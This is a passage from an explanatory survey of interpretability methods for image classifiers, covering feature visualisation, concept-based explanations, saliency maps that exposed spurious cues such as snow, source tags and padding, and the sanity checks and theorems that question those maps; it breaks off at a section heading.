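Most work applying sparse autoencoders to images concerns architectures other than CNNs. *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) uses vision transformers, and *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) covers transformer encoders, image generators and models that combine vision with language. One exception, cited in *Sparse Autoencoders Bridge The Deep Learning Model and The Brain* (2025), is *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024), which applied the method to the early layers of a CNN. People usually interpret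 a feature by looking at the images that activate it most, but *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* (2025) warns that this may fail in vision transformers when the feature does not correspond to one place in the image.

### Images made to excite a unit

Feature visualisation replaces example photographs with a synthetic image. An optimiser starts from random noise and repeatedly adjusts the pixels to increase the response $a_u$ of one unit, with a penalty $\mathcal{R}$ that discourages unnatural patterns:

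$$x^* = \arg\max_x \big[a_u(x) - \mathcal{R}(x)\big]$$

This is attractive for audits because it needs no photographs, so it might reveal a cue that is missing from the auditing set.

However, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, found that networks process such images very differently from natural ones. They made a synthetic image for each class of Inception-V1 and compared the network's responses to it, layer by layer, with its responses to real photographs of that class. They scaled the similarity so that 1 is typical for two photographs of the same class and 0 is typical for photographs of different classes. Throughout the first two thirds of the network, the similarity was close to 0, so the responses to a synthetic cat were about as similar to those for cat photographs as the responses to pizza photographs were. The similarity rose in the last third,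 but that does not prove that the network reached its answer in the same way for both kinds of image.

The researchers also showed that a developer could fake the visualisations. They added a small circuit that distinguished photographs from synthetic images with 99.5% accuracy and switched a unit's behaviour accordingly. A unit that responds to feathers in photographs could then produce a visualisation of a doughnut. The network's accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

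Even a visualisation that has not been manipulated shows only what activates a unit most. If one unit responds 1 to tags and 0.9 to grass, and another responds 1 to tags and 0 to grass, feature visualisation can produce the same picture of a tag for both. Geirhos and colleagues prove more generally that one can infer almost nothing about an unknown function's other values from its maximum. They recommend feature visualisation for forming hypotheses but not for confirming them.

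### Starting from a vocabulary

Two methods from 2026 avoid unnamed patterns by starting with words. In *ConEx*, the language model GPT-4o lists visual attributes for each class, such as "red shoulder patches" for a red-winged blackbird. A segmentation model, GroundedSAM, then searches photographs of the class for each attribute. ConEx keeps attributes that appear in at least 15% of the photographs and have an average overlap (IoU) with the object of at least 20%. It uses the marked segments to build a CAV for each remaining attribute, masking the segments' surroundings at every layer of the CNN. The final saliency map combines the location of each concept with its LRP relevance.

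ConEx did better than ACE with a ResNet-50 on ImageNet. Adding concepts in order of importance gave an insertion score of 51.2, against 44.9 for ACE. Removing them gave a deletion score of 8.7, against 10.8 for ACE (lower is better). In a study with 58 people, participants matched a highlighted concept to the right set of examples 72% of the time with ConEx and 58% with ACE.

The filters are a serious problem for finding shortcuts, though. A tag in the corner of an X-ray would fail the second filter because it does not overlap the lungs, and GPT-4o would be unlikely to list it as a sign of pneumonia anyway. The paper presents excluding spurious correlations as a strength of its maps, but an explanation is less faithful if it leaves out a correlation the network relies on.

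*Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) uses a broader vocabulary and looks for combinations of concepts that decide a prediction. The method turns each word into a direction with the image-and-text model CLIP and learns linear maps between CLIP's activation space and the studied network's. It can then erase chosen concepts from the network's response to an image and let the network's final part classify what is left.

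An abductive explanation is a minimal set of concepts that is enough to preserve the prediction when the researchers erase all the others. A contrastive explanation is a minimal set whose erasure changes the prediction. For a hypothetical pneumonia classifier, they would be:

| The network predicts pneumonia if it detects | Abductive explanations | Contrastive explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Diseased lungs or a tag | {lungs}, {tag} | {lungs, tag} |
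| Diseased lungs and a tag | {lungs, tag} | {lungs}, {tag} |

To make the search manageable, Canizales and colleagues assume that restoring an erased concept never turns the network away from its original prediction. A tag that counts against the class would violate this assumption.

Canizales and colleagues tested CLIP itself, ResNet18 and VGG19 on everyday photographs and satellite images. An image could have hundreds of explanations, but ten or fewer usually covered all the images in a group, such as all correctly classified cars. They used a language model, Gemini 3 Pro, to judge which concepts were relevant to each class. Fully plausible explanations outnumbered fully implausible ones, and a considerable share mixed relevant and irrelevant concepts. CLIP had the largest share of plausible explanations, followed closely by ResNet, and VGG had the smallest. They caution that VGG's result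 may reflect a poor linear map to CLIP rather than worse reasoning by the network.

### Looking, naming and judging

A concept name taken from a vocabulary can still be wrong. "Fairy" and "coal" were among the most common explanations for CLIP's recognition of farmland in satellite images. These directions presumably stand for some colour or texture in the fields, but someone would have to look at the images to find out.

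People do not always agree on what to call the concepts these methods find. In tests of ACE, 30 participants picked the odd one out of six image pieces 99% of the time, so the groups looked coherent. But when they described a group in one word, only 56% on average chose the most common word or a synonym. ACE can also split what people would call one concept, as when it separated wavy, calm and shiny sea. Fel and colleagues acknowledge that some of CRAFT's concepts are hard to label and may invite confirmation bias. An auditor who expects a network to use fur may well see fur in an ambiguous set of crops.

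Even when a concept has been named correctly, whether it is spurious depends on the class and the task. The VGG-16 filter that detected watermarks also helped the network recognise a puma by its whiskers and a spider's web by its threads. Achtibat and colleagues suggest correcting such a filter only for the affected classes, because removing it could harm the others. To understand the basketball result, Ghorbani and colleagues looked through 50 training photographs and found jerseys in 48 of them. A jersey is reasonable evidence for a program that sorts sports photographs, but a spurious cue for one that must find basketballs on a shop shelf.

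## Which spurious cues have saliency maps exposed?

Saliency maps are known for finding shortcuts largely because of three cases. One classifier recognised wolves by snow, another recognised horses by a copyright tag, and a third, the only complete CNN of the three, recognised aeroplanes partly by the padding around the photographs.

### Wolves in the snow

Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photographs, chosen so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. They ran the photographs through the first layers of Inception, a CNN that Google had already trained, and fitted a logistic regression to the outputs. On 60 more photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, whatever the animal's colour, position or pose. This established the shortcut without relying on any explanation of the classifier's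 decisions.

The researchers then showed ten of the classifier's predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine learning course. Eight were correct. In the other two, the classifier labeled a husky in snow "wolf" and a wolf without snow "husky". The students said whether they trusted the classifier and how they thought it worked, then answered again after seeing LIME's explanations of the same ten predictions. Three evaluators judged whether each answer mentioned the snow or the background.

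| | Before LIME | After LIME |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Named snow or the background | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

This is a large change, although almost half of the students had suspected the snow before they saw any explanation. Some of the others might have thought of it on a second look, and the experiment had no control group that saw the photographs twice without LIME. The cue was also very easy to spot, since snow was in every training photograph of a wolf and filled areas that LIME could highlight separately from the animal.

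### A tag on the horse photographs

*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, by Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, reported a cue that nobody had planted. They studied two classifiers on Pascal VOC 2007, a benchmark of 9,963 photographs labelled with 20 kinds of object. One was a CNN, and the other used Fisher vectors, an older technique that describes small patches by the directions of their edges, summarises these descriptions for eight areas of the image, and passes the summary to a linear classifier.

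The CNN and the Fisher vector classifier recognized horses almost equally well, with average precisions of 81.6% and 80.5%. But the CNN's LRP maps highlighted the horse and rider, while the Fisher vector maps highlighted the lower left corner, which contained a tag naming the source of the photograph. About a fifth of the horse photographs had such a tag, which researchers had not noticed in years of using the benchmark.

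Lapuschkin and colleagues edited photographs to confirm that the Fisher vector classifier relied on the tag. When they removed the tag from a horse photograph, the Fisher vector classifier no longer recognised the horse, while the CNN's output hardly changed. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car in a meadow, the Fisher vector classifier's answer changed from "car" to "horse". The meadow alone could not explain the error, since the answer was correct without the tag.

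The horse case is therefore good evidence for LRP, but it is not an example of a CNN using a shortcut. Retellings can obscure this. Fraunhofer HHI's *Spectral Relevance Analysis*, a short summary from the German institute where some of the researchers work, mentions only a "state-of-the-art machine learning model". The CNN's design may not be why it avoided the shortcut. It had been pretrained on ImageNet, which includes zebras and sorrel horses, so it already had filters suited to horses. The Fisher vector classifier had only the smaller dataset, and it treated image areas separately, which made it easy to rely on one corner.

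### Clustering the maps

To find the tag, people had to look through individual maps. This takes a long time, and a cue that appears in only a few images is easy to miss. Lapuschkin and colleagues partly automated the search with spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), which sorts the maps for a class into groups:

1. LRP produces a saliency map for every image of the class.
2. The program shrinks each map to a 20 × 20 grid by adding up the attributions in each block.
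3. It links each map to the few maps most similar to it.
4. It looks for groups of maps that have many links to one another and few to the rest.
5. A person inspects the groups and decides what each has in common.

The fourth step uses a matrix $W$, in which $w_{ij}$ is 1 if maps $i$ and $j$ are linked and 0 otherwise. A diagonal matrix $D$ holds the number of links of each map, and the program computes the eigenvalues of

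$$L = D - W$$

The number of zero eigenvalues equals the number of separate groups. Suppose three maps highlight a tag and three highlight a horse, and each map is linked only to the other two of its kind. The eigenvalues are 0, 0, 3, 3, 3 and 3, so there are two groups. Adding one link between a tag map and a horse map changes them to 0, 0.44, 3, 3, 3 and 4.56. Only one zero remains, but the jump from 0.44 to 3, called an eigengap, still indicates two groups. In practice, SpRAy rescales $L$ so that classes of different sizes can be compared. An ordinary clustering method then uses the eigenvectors to assign each map to a group.

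The Fisher vector classifier's saliency maps for horses formed four groups. One highlighted the horse and rider, another highlighted hurdles and other show-jumping surroundings, and two highlighted the tag, one in portrait photographs and the other in landscape photographs. The CNN's maps formed a single group. Clustering the photographs themselves grouped them by scene and colour, so it did not isolate the tag.

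The tag probably formed two groups because its position depends on the photograph's shape. SpRAy compares maps position by position, so a cue that moved between images would be harder to find. Clear groups can also serve as labels for which images contain a cue, as in Delzer and Bender's experiments.

### Padding around the aeroplanes

SpRAy also found a shortcut in the CNN. This network needed square inputs, so the researchers had scaled each photograph to 256 pixels on its longest side, filled the empty strips by repeating its edge pixels, and cropped the result to 227 × 227. In a landscape photograph with the common 3:2 proportions, the strips would take up about a quarter of the input. The strips were usually plain blue in photographs of aeroplanes in the air.

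Lapuschkin and colleagues had already inspected the CNN's maps for all 20 classes and missed the problem. Unusually large gaps between the eigenvalues for "aeroplane" then led them to a small group of maps with high attributions along the top and bottom edges. The cue was padding that was not in the original photographs, so looking through them could not have revealed it.

To check that the padding mattered, the researchers made the images square in other ways. Every alternative lowered the average "aeroplane" score of aeroplane photographs, random noise the most and sky-blue strips the least. The noise result is ambiguous by itself because noisy strips, like masks, might disturb the network for other reasons. But sky-blue strips also raised the aeroplane score of photographs without aeroplanes, which is much harder to explain unless the CNN used plain borders as evidence of an aeroplane.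 The effect was stronger for strips at the top and bottom than at the sides, as the maps had suggested.

The CNN relied partly on the padding, but on average most of its evidence for aeroplanes still came from the aeroplanes themselves, so a summary of where the attributions fell would have looked reassuring.

Image preparation may also have introduced a spurious cue in a more recent case. Tinauer, Sackl and colleagues (2025), in *Skull-stripping induces shortcut learning in MRI-based Alzheimer's disease classification*, trained 3D CNNs to distinguish brain scans of people with Alzheimer's disease from those of healthy people. Skull-stripping, a common step that removes everything outside the brain, raised accuracy from 71.1% to 81.6%. Networks trained on stripped scans in pure black and white also reached 81.6%, so the task did not require the shades of grey inside the brain. LRP maps highlighted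 the brain's outline, which stripping makes sharper.

Tinauer and colleagues call reliance on the brain's outline a shortcut, but it is less clearly spurious than the padding. Alzheimer's disease shrinks the brain, so the outline carries real information about the illness. Retraining on black-and-white scans also shows what information a network can do without, but doesn't establish what the original network used.

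### From 20 classes to 1,000

A person can compare the eigenvalues of 20 classes, but hardly those of the 1,000 classes in ImageNet. Anders, Weber and colleagues (2020), in *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*, therefore gave each class a separability score, which is high when the groups of maps are far apart compared with the spread inside each group. They applied this to a VGG-16 and inspected the classes with high scores. (The title refers to a horse in Berlin that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its examiner's body language.)

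Saliency maps have exposed watermarks on photographs of garbage trucks and cartons, and mannequin heads above stoles. The "laptop" class contained many nearly identical computer-generated pictures of a laptop lid, and some mountain bikes had a grey border around them. For "swimming trunks", one group of maps highlighted bare male torsos.

A high score is a reason to inspect a class, but a low score doesn't rule out a spurious cue. Anders and colleagues compared the scores with their own judgement of which classes contained suspicious cues. Among the 20 highest-scoring classes, the scores separated those with suspicious cues from the rest. Among the 20 lowest-scoring classes and 63 random ones, the scores did little better than chance, and even some of the lowest-scoring classes contained a suspicious cue. The torsos also formed only the third most distinct group in their class, behind two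 groups of ordinary swimming trunks.

An experiment with coloured digits showed that SpRAy can miss a cue the network uses. Anders and colleagues trained ten small CNNs to read handwritten digits, and for each network they coloured a fifth of the examples of one digit. In six networks, the maps for that digit separated clearly. Five of those six were right less than 30% of the time when every test digit had the colour, so they had learned the shortcut. The network trained with coloured eights also seemed to use the colour, since it tended to mistake other coloured digits for eights, but its separability score was close to zero.

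### Does a highlighted cue change the answer?

For some of the ImageNet cues, Anders and colleagues pasted the cue onto every test image from 100 classes. A fall in accuracy might only mean that the cue covered part of the object, so they compared two copies of the VGG-16 that had been trained further. One was trained on the usual images, and the other on images with the cue added across many classes, so that the cue no longer predicted any one class. If the second copy does much better on the altered test images, the first was probably relying on the cue.

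| Class | Pasted cue | Advantage of the copy trained to ignore it |
|---|---|---|
| Jigsaw puzzle | Outlines of puzzle pieces | Large |
| Carton | Chinese characters across the centre | Clear |
| Stole | Mannequin head | Slight |
| Garbage truck | Watermark in the lower left | Very slight at best |
| Carton | Watermark in the lower right | None visible |
| Stole | Rounded image corners | None visible |

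The garbage truck result surprised the researchers because the LRP maps had highlighted the watermark strongly. The watermark may add to the evidence in a picture of a garbage truck but be too weak to make the model classify another object as one. Pasting the watermark onto other pictures tests only whether it can change the classification. To test whether it adds evidence, one would remove it from the garbage truck pictures, as Lapuschkin and colleagues did with the horse tag. The outlines of jigsaw pieces had the largest effect, but they seem the least spurious of the cues, since they are what make a picture a jigsaw puzzle.

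Some cues, such as torsos, vary too much to paste. For these, the researchers trained a CAV to represent the cue and shifted the network's activations in that direction. With a CAV for the mannequin heads at one intermediate layer, the average rescaled logit fell from 0.91 to 0.48 for the correct class and rose from 0.11 to 0.53 for "stole". The direction therefore favours "stole", but this result doesn't establish that it represents mannequin heads, because a CAV trained on these photographs could also have picked up the fabric. LRP maps of the CAV at that layer did highlight both the head and the stole.

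### Why these cues were easy to find

Except for the coloured digits, these cues occupied their own part of the image. Whether the cue was small, like the tag and the watermarks, or larger, like the snow and the padding, a person could see that the highlighted pixels lay outside the object and could name what was there.

The cues were also present in the images that people inspected. Because a fifth of the horse photographs had the tag, a random sample of ten had an 89% chance of including at least one tagged photograph. If only one in a hundred had it, the chance would be about 10%. SpRAy improves the odds by processing every available image, but LRP still has to be run on images that contain the cue.

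In the best-supported cases, researchers could do more than look at the maps. They could cut out a tag or replace a strip of padding and see whether the CNN's answer changed. Without such a test, a watermark highlighted in a map is weak evidence of a shortcut, as the garbage trucks suggest. *Feature salience* (2026) reports that explanations are driven by how much a feature stands out rather than by how useful it is for the task.

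## Do saliency maps show what the network learned or what stands out in the picture?

A watermark has sharp edges and strong contrast, so a saliency map might highlight it whether or not the network relies on it. One test is to change the network and keep the picture the same. If the map hardly changes, it contains little information about the network.

### Random weights and random labels

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, built two tests on this idea. In one, they replaced the weights of a trained Inception v3 network with random numbers, starting with the layer that computes the logits and working down through the 17 blocks until no learned weights were left. After each step, they compared the new map with the original.

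In the other test, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. Such a network does no better than guessing on new images, so its maps should differ from those of a network trained on the correct labels. They ran this test with small networks, including a CNN, on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing.

Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed both tests. Guided backpropagation failed, both alone and combined with Grad-CAM. With Inception v3, the maps of a bird from these two failing methods looked the same no matter how many layers were random. With shuffled labels, guided backpropagation's map of a digit did change, but it still gave positive attributions to most of the digit. The results depended partly on how the researchers measured similarity. By the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares local brightness,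 contrast and pattern, Grad-CAM's maps for Inception v3 stayed about as similar to the originals as guided backpropagation's did.

Integrated gradients and gradient times input gave mixed results because both multiply something like a gradient by the pixel values. The table shows this multiplication for four pixels of a white digit on a black background, using random gradients.

| | Background | Digit | Digit | Background |
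|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel value | 0 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Random gradient A | 0.5 | 0.4 | −0.7 | 0.2 |
| Attribution with A | 0 | 0.36 | −0.56 | 0 |
| Random gradient B | −0.6 | −0.5 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Attribution with B | 0 | −0.45 | 0.48 | 0 |

Both maps show the digit on a dark background when plotted in absolute values, and differ only in their signs, although neither network has learned anything. Adebayo and colleagues found the same with Inception v3. The rank correlation between signed maps fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized, but the absolute-value maps still resembled the original and showed the bird's outline.

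### Why a random network can draw edges

The maps that failed look much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that marks sharp changes in brightness without a network. Adebayo and colleagues use a CNN with a single filter, a ReLU and a final sum to explain the resemblance.

In a one-dimensional example, a row of pixels has the values 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1 and a filter has two random weights, −0.8 and 0.5. The filter's response is 0 in the dark part and −0.3 in the bright part, so the ReLU blocks the gradient in both. Where dark meets bright, the response is 0.5 and the gradient passes. The saliency map is −0.8 at the last dark pixel, 0.5 at the first bright one and 0 everywhere else. A filter with weights −0.6 and 0.2 would mark the same two pixels. Other weights can give different maps, but away from the borders of the image, the gradient is constant within any uniform area and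 can change only at edges, where different ReLUs are active.

This applies to the plain gradient too, so it doesn't fully explain why guided backpropagation does worse in deep networks. Adebayo and colleagues cite a theoretical analysis by Nie, Zhang and Patel, who found that guided backpropagation partly reconstructs the input image and, under certain conditions, does so even with random weights. Its special treatment of ReLUs seems to be responsible. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*, Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023) applied guided backpropagation to EfficientDet-D0, a detector that has no ReLUs, and it behaved like the plain gradient and gave noisy maps.

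### Is the randomisation test fair?

The choice of images may explain some sanity-check results. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, point out that a handwritten digit is the only thing in its image. A good map of a trained network should highlight the digit, and a map of a random network may well highlight it too, so the two maps can look alike even if the method works properly.

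They therefore designed tasks in which the correct map differs from what stands out. In one, they placed a photograph from one group of ImageNet classes, such as an espresso, next to one from another group, such as a baboon, and trained a ResNet18 to name only the class from the first group. Guided backpropagation highlighted both photographs before this training and only the espresso afterwards. The evidence consists of example maps, but the task is closer to an audit than the original test was, because an auditor wants to know which of two visible things, such as the lungs and a tag, the network uses.

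Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) criticise how these checks are scored in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*. They prove that random noise gets a nearly perfect SSIM score, because the test rewards dissimilarity and two unrelated patterns of noise are highly dissimilar. The gradients of deep ReLU networks resemble noise, so gradient methods have an advantage unrelated to faithfulness.

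They also argue that a faithful map should partly survive when only the upper layers are random. If the lower layers don't respond to the smooth surface of a lake, no layer above them can use it, and the lake should stay dark in the map. Strong responses also tend to remain influential. They prove that if one group of units responds at least ten times as strongly as another group of the same size, the chance that random weights let the weaker group outweigh a positive contribution from the stronger one is about 3% at most. This is a good objection to comparing maps halfway through the test, but it doesn't explain why guided backpropagation's map stayed the same when every layer was random.

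Binder and colleagues developed these arguments to explain why two kinds of test disagreed. On three CNNs, they had blurred the patches with the highest attributions and measured how far the prediction fell. Guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP did much better than plain gradients, gradient times input and integrated gradients, which is roughly the reverse of their ranking in randomisation tests. The researchers, several of whom had helped to develop LRP, acknowledge that testing with altered images is imperfect too. They recommend using randomisation only to check whether a map depends on the network at all.

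Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tried to repair the test. One of their versions makes all the weights random at once and measures how much more disordered the map becomes:

$$q = \frac{H(\text{random}) - H(\text{trained})}{H(\text{trained})}$$

Here $H$ is the entropy of the histogram of the map's attributions. If the trained network's attributions fall evenly into two bins and the random network's into four, the entropy doubles and $q$ is 1.

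With this score, guided backpropagation ranked above plain gradients and SmoothGrad. No method was consistently the best, and all scored poorly in absolute terms, although every map changed at least somewhat. In some settings, a map of random numbers ranked above LRP with the epsilon rule, Grad-CAM or SmoothGrad. Hedström and colleagues also rated the reliability of the original and repaired tests at between 0.52 and 0.74, where 1 is perfect.

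The result can depend on the network as much as on the method. In experiments by Padmanabhan and colleagues, guided backpropagation scored 7 for sensitivity with EfficientDet-D0, but 5 with SSD and 1 with Faster R-CNN, both older detectors. These scores are rough because they came from people's judgements of 15 detections, but they are a reason to repeat the test for each network before relying on a method.

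### A watermark that carries no information

A map can depend on the weights and still highlight things that are useless for the task. In an early example, *Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?* (2019) replaced part of every training image with random noise, and the CNN's saliency maps still gave attribution to that patch.

In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues tested this with a more realistic cue. They made three versions of a dataset of 9,600 photographs, half of cats and half of dogs. In the class-dependent version, a pale, translucent watermark appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats. In the balanced version, it appeared on half of each. The third version had no watermarks. They trained 25 small CNNs on each version, then measured their AUROC on new photographs prepared in each of the three ways.

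| Watermarks in training | Tested on class-dependent | Tested on balanced | Tested on none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class-dependent | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| Balanced | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| None | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.90 |

The AUROC of the networks in the top row fell from 0.92 to 0.79 when the watermark no longer predicted the class, so they had learned to use it as a shortcut. The balanced networks did equally well on all three kinds of photograph.

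The researchers then made a copy of every test photograph with the watermark and another without it. They computed saliency maps with five methods, including Gradient SHAP, which uses gradients to approximate SHAP values. Their measure is the average absolute attribution of the watermark's pixels divided by the average over the whole image, so a value of 2 means that the watermark got twice its share. These are the averages for photographs with the watermark:

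| Method | Trained on class-dependent | Trained on balanced | Trained on none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deconvolution | 1.4 | 1.3 | 1.8 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.8 | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Gradient SHAP | 1.8 | 1.7 | 2.3 |
| LRP, epsilon rule | 1.9 | 1.7 | 2.2 |
| LRP, alpha-beta rule | 2.0 | 1.7 | 3.0 |

The first column of numbers is barely higher than the second, but it should be clearly the highest if the maps revealed the shortcut. Attribution to the watermark was highest for the networks that had never seen one. An edge detector, which uses no network, scored 1.7.

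Whether the photograph had a watermark explained 45% to 67% of the variation in this measure ($R^2$), depending on the method. Whether the network had trained on class-dependent or balanced watermarks explained only 2% to 3%. Including the networks trained without watermarks raises the share explained by training to 8% to 31%, but this does not help find shortcuts, because those networks had not learned one.

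An auditor usually has only one network and can't compare it with one trained on balanced data. A watermark highlighted in its saliency map would look much the same whether or not the network had learned to use it as a shortcut. The finding that a classifier used a source tag to recognise horses is better supported, because the researchers also removed the tag and pasted it onto another picture.

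### Bright pixels and a black baseline

To find out why the watermark got so much attribution, Clark and colleagues repeated the experiment with the colour scale reversed, so that black was 1 and white was 0. The networks classified the photographs just as well, but gradient SHAP and LRP with the epsilon rule now gave the watermark's area less attribution when the watermark was there than when it was absent. Integrated gradients did the same, except in networks trained without watermarks, where there was no visible difference.

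These three methods are closely related to gradient times input, which gives a bright pixel with a value of 0.9 and a gradient of 0.5 an attribution of 0.45. On the reversed scale, the pixel's value is 0.1 and the gradient of an equivalent network is −0.5, so the attribution is only −0.05. Part of these methods' apparent preference for salient features therefore comes from treating zero as absence. Deconvolution and the alpha-beta rule still favoured the watermark on the reversed scale, presumably because of its edges.

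A second study changed the lightness of whole pictures. The researchers separated 30,000 photographs of animals and vehicles into channels for hue, lightness and saturation. In the class-dependent version, they darkened half of the animal photographs and lightened half of the vehicle photographs. The AUROC of networks trained on these pictures fell from 0.97 to 0.64 when lightness no longer depended on the class.

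A network that uses darkness as a sign of an animal relies on lightness in both dark and bright pictures. But four of the five methods gave the lightness channel more attribution in lightened pictures and less in darkened ones, regardless of how the network had been trained. The fifth, deconvolution, behaved as a useful method should. It gave lightness extra attribution in both darkened and lightened pictures, and only when lightness had depended on the class in training. However, the difference was slight, and deconvolution showed no such ability with the watermarks.

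### Suppressors

A network can also have a good reason to use a watermark that says nothing about the class. Suppose pixel $a$ shows part of a dog underneath a watermark, while pixel $b$ shows only the watermark. Let $o$ be 1 for a dog and 0 for a cat, and let $w$ be 1 if the watermark is present and 0 otherwise:

$$a = o + w, \qquad b = w, \qquad S = a - b = o$$

If the watermark is equally common on cats and dogs, $b$ alone does not help predict the class, but subtracting it from $a$ removes the watermark and leaves a perfect logit $S$. A feature like $b$ is called a suppressor. For the same reason, linear classifiers gave a CAV a misleading direction when they subtracted brightness to separate striped photographs from others.

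For a dog with a watermark, gradient times input assigns 2 to $a$ and −1 to $b$. The attribution to $b$ is faithful because the network does use $b$. An erasure test would confirm this, since setting $b$ to 0 changes the logit from 1 to 2. But the network does not use the watermark as a shortcut, so a developer who saw it highlighted and forced the network to ignore it could make the network less accurate.

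But suppression cannot be the main explanation for the watermark results. The watermark received the most attribution in networks trained on images without watermarks, which could not have learned to subtract it.

### How far the watermark result reaches

*Feature salience* concludes that the maps depend mainly on the picture and little on the model. The experiment better supports a narrower claim, because it varied how informative the watermark was during training, whereas a map's faithfulness depends on what affects the network's output. The networks trained without watermarks had an AUROC of 0.90 on clean photographs but only 0.85 on those with class-dependent watermarks, so the unfamiliar watermark affected their outputs. A map that highlights it may therefore be faithful, even though these networks had learned nothing about watermarks.

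The balanced networks are a bigger problem for saliency maps, since the watermark hardly affected their accuracy. But the researchers took absolute values, which may have hidden a difference between these networks and the shortcut networks. If two watermark pixels have attributions of 2 and 2 in one network, and 2 and −2 in another, the average absolute value is 2 in both. The totals are 4 and 0, so the watermark counts towards "dog" in the first network and has no net effect in the second. Signs also separated trained from random networks in Adebayo and colleagues' tests of integrated gradients. A signed comparison might have distinguished the shortcut from the balanced networks better.

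The study also tested only five methods, with default settings, on one CNN design with three convolutional layers. It did not include plain gradients, Grad-CAM or any occlusion method, which covers parts of the image. Occlusion seems especially worth testing, because covering a watermark that the network ignores should leave the logit unchanged.

Even so, a bright watermark in a heatmap is not enough to conclude that the network has learned a shortcut, though people usually read heatmaps that way. In these experiments, that conclusion would have been wrong for two of the three groups of networks.

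### A mathematical limit

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that some questions about a network can't be answered reliably from its attributions. Their theorem covers methods that satisfy completeness and linearity. Completeness means that the attributions add up to the change in output from the baseline. Linearity means that if a model adds up separate functions of its features, each feature gets the attribution that its own function would give it. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties.

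Suppose a tag has a brightness $t$ of 0.8, the baseline is black, and the tag contributes $f(t)$ to the logit independently of everything else. Completeness and linearity then fix its attribution at $f(0.8) - f(0)$. Four networks could have these functions:

| $f(t)$ | Tag's attribution | If the tag becomes slightly brighter, the logit |
|---|---|---|
| $1.25t$ | 1 | rises |
| $\min(2t,\ 1)$ | 1 | stays the same |
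| $\min(2t,\ 1.8 - t)$ | 1 | falls |
| $\lvert 2t - 0.8 \rvert$ | 0 | rises |

A small change could have any effect when the attribution is 1, and the network may still be sensitive to the tag when the attribution is 0.

The theorem concerns a user deciding between two descriptions of how the output behaves near the current image, such as "the tag affects the logit" and "it does not". For any rule based only on the attributions, sensitivity (how reliably it detects an effect) and specificity (how reliably it recognises that there is none) add up to no more than 1 in the worst case over all possible networks. Random guessing also achieves 1, since answering "the tag affects the logit" 70% of the time, regardless of the attributions, gives 0.7 + 0.3 = 1.

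The assumptions are mild. The feature must be able to vary continuously around its current value, and the baseline must include values outside the range in question, as a black image usually does. The networks must also be flexible enough to combine any behaviour near the image with many different behaviours farther away. ReLU networks of reasonable size are flexible enough because they can join straight pieces in almost any way. The theorem covers the worst case, which might not arise in trained networks, but Bilodeau and colleagues also found failures on average, in theory for polynomial models and in experiments on eight tabular and image datasets.

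Integrated gradients can still be informative despite the theorem. In the table, the attribution equals the amount the logit would fall if the tag turned black, which may be what an auditor wants to know. The two are equal because the tag acts independently of the other features. When features interact, as in the earlier example of a classifier that needs both the object and the tag, a feature can get zero attribution even though removing it would change the classifier's decision.

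Other questions can still be answered too. The gradient correctly describes the effect of very small changes, and most methods work for linear models. For larger changes, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend running the network many times with different values of the feature. Comparing the outputs at brightnesses of 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 would distinguish all four networks in the table. This method is simple and direct, but the auditor has to know which feature to vary.

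### When methods disagree

Different saliency methods often highlight different parts of the same image. *Rethinking Explainer Trust* (Somani and Prasad, 2025) compared several methods on one ResNet-50. On Pascal VOC photographs, the overlap (IoU) between the regions highlighted by Grad-CAM and LIME was often below 0.4, and other pairs of methods had similarly low overlaps. For comparison, two regions of equal size that share half their pixels have an IoU of 0.33.

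Some disagreement between saliency maps is expected, since Grad-CAM produces smooth, coarse areas and LIME selects whole superpixels. The methods also measure different things, so two maps can differ without either being wrong. Researchers have shown that people can deliberately manipulate saliency maps.

Somani and Prasad also compared the maps with outlines of the objects. Grad-CAM had an average IoU of 0.70 on Pascal VOC, integrated gradients 0.55, LIME 0.46 and Kernel SHAP 0.40. These figures are relevant to their goal of using the maps to help outline objects, but they don't rank the methods by faithfulness.

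They suggest treating agreement between methods as a sign of stability, but not as ground truth. Methods can agree because they share a bias. In the watermark study, all five methods highlighted the watermark, even in the balanced networks, which had no shortcut to learn.

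## Can explanations reveal a cue that nobody suspects?

Suppose a hospital gives an engineer a trained network that grades arthritis in knee X-rays. The network relies on a hospital tag, but the engineer has never considered tags. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) asked whether post hoc explanations would reveal the tag to an engineer in this position. This was doubtful because TCAV scores only the concepts that someone chooses to test, and a saliency map of an untagged image can be identical for two classifiers even if only one would use a tag, as in the toy example.

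### Planting the cue

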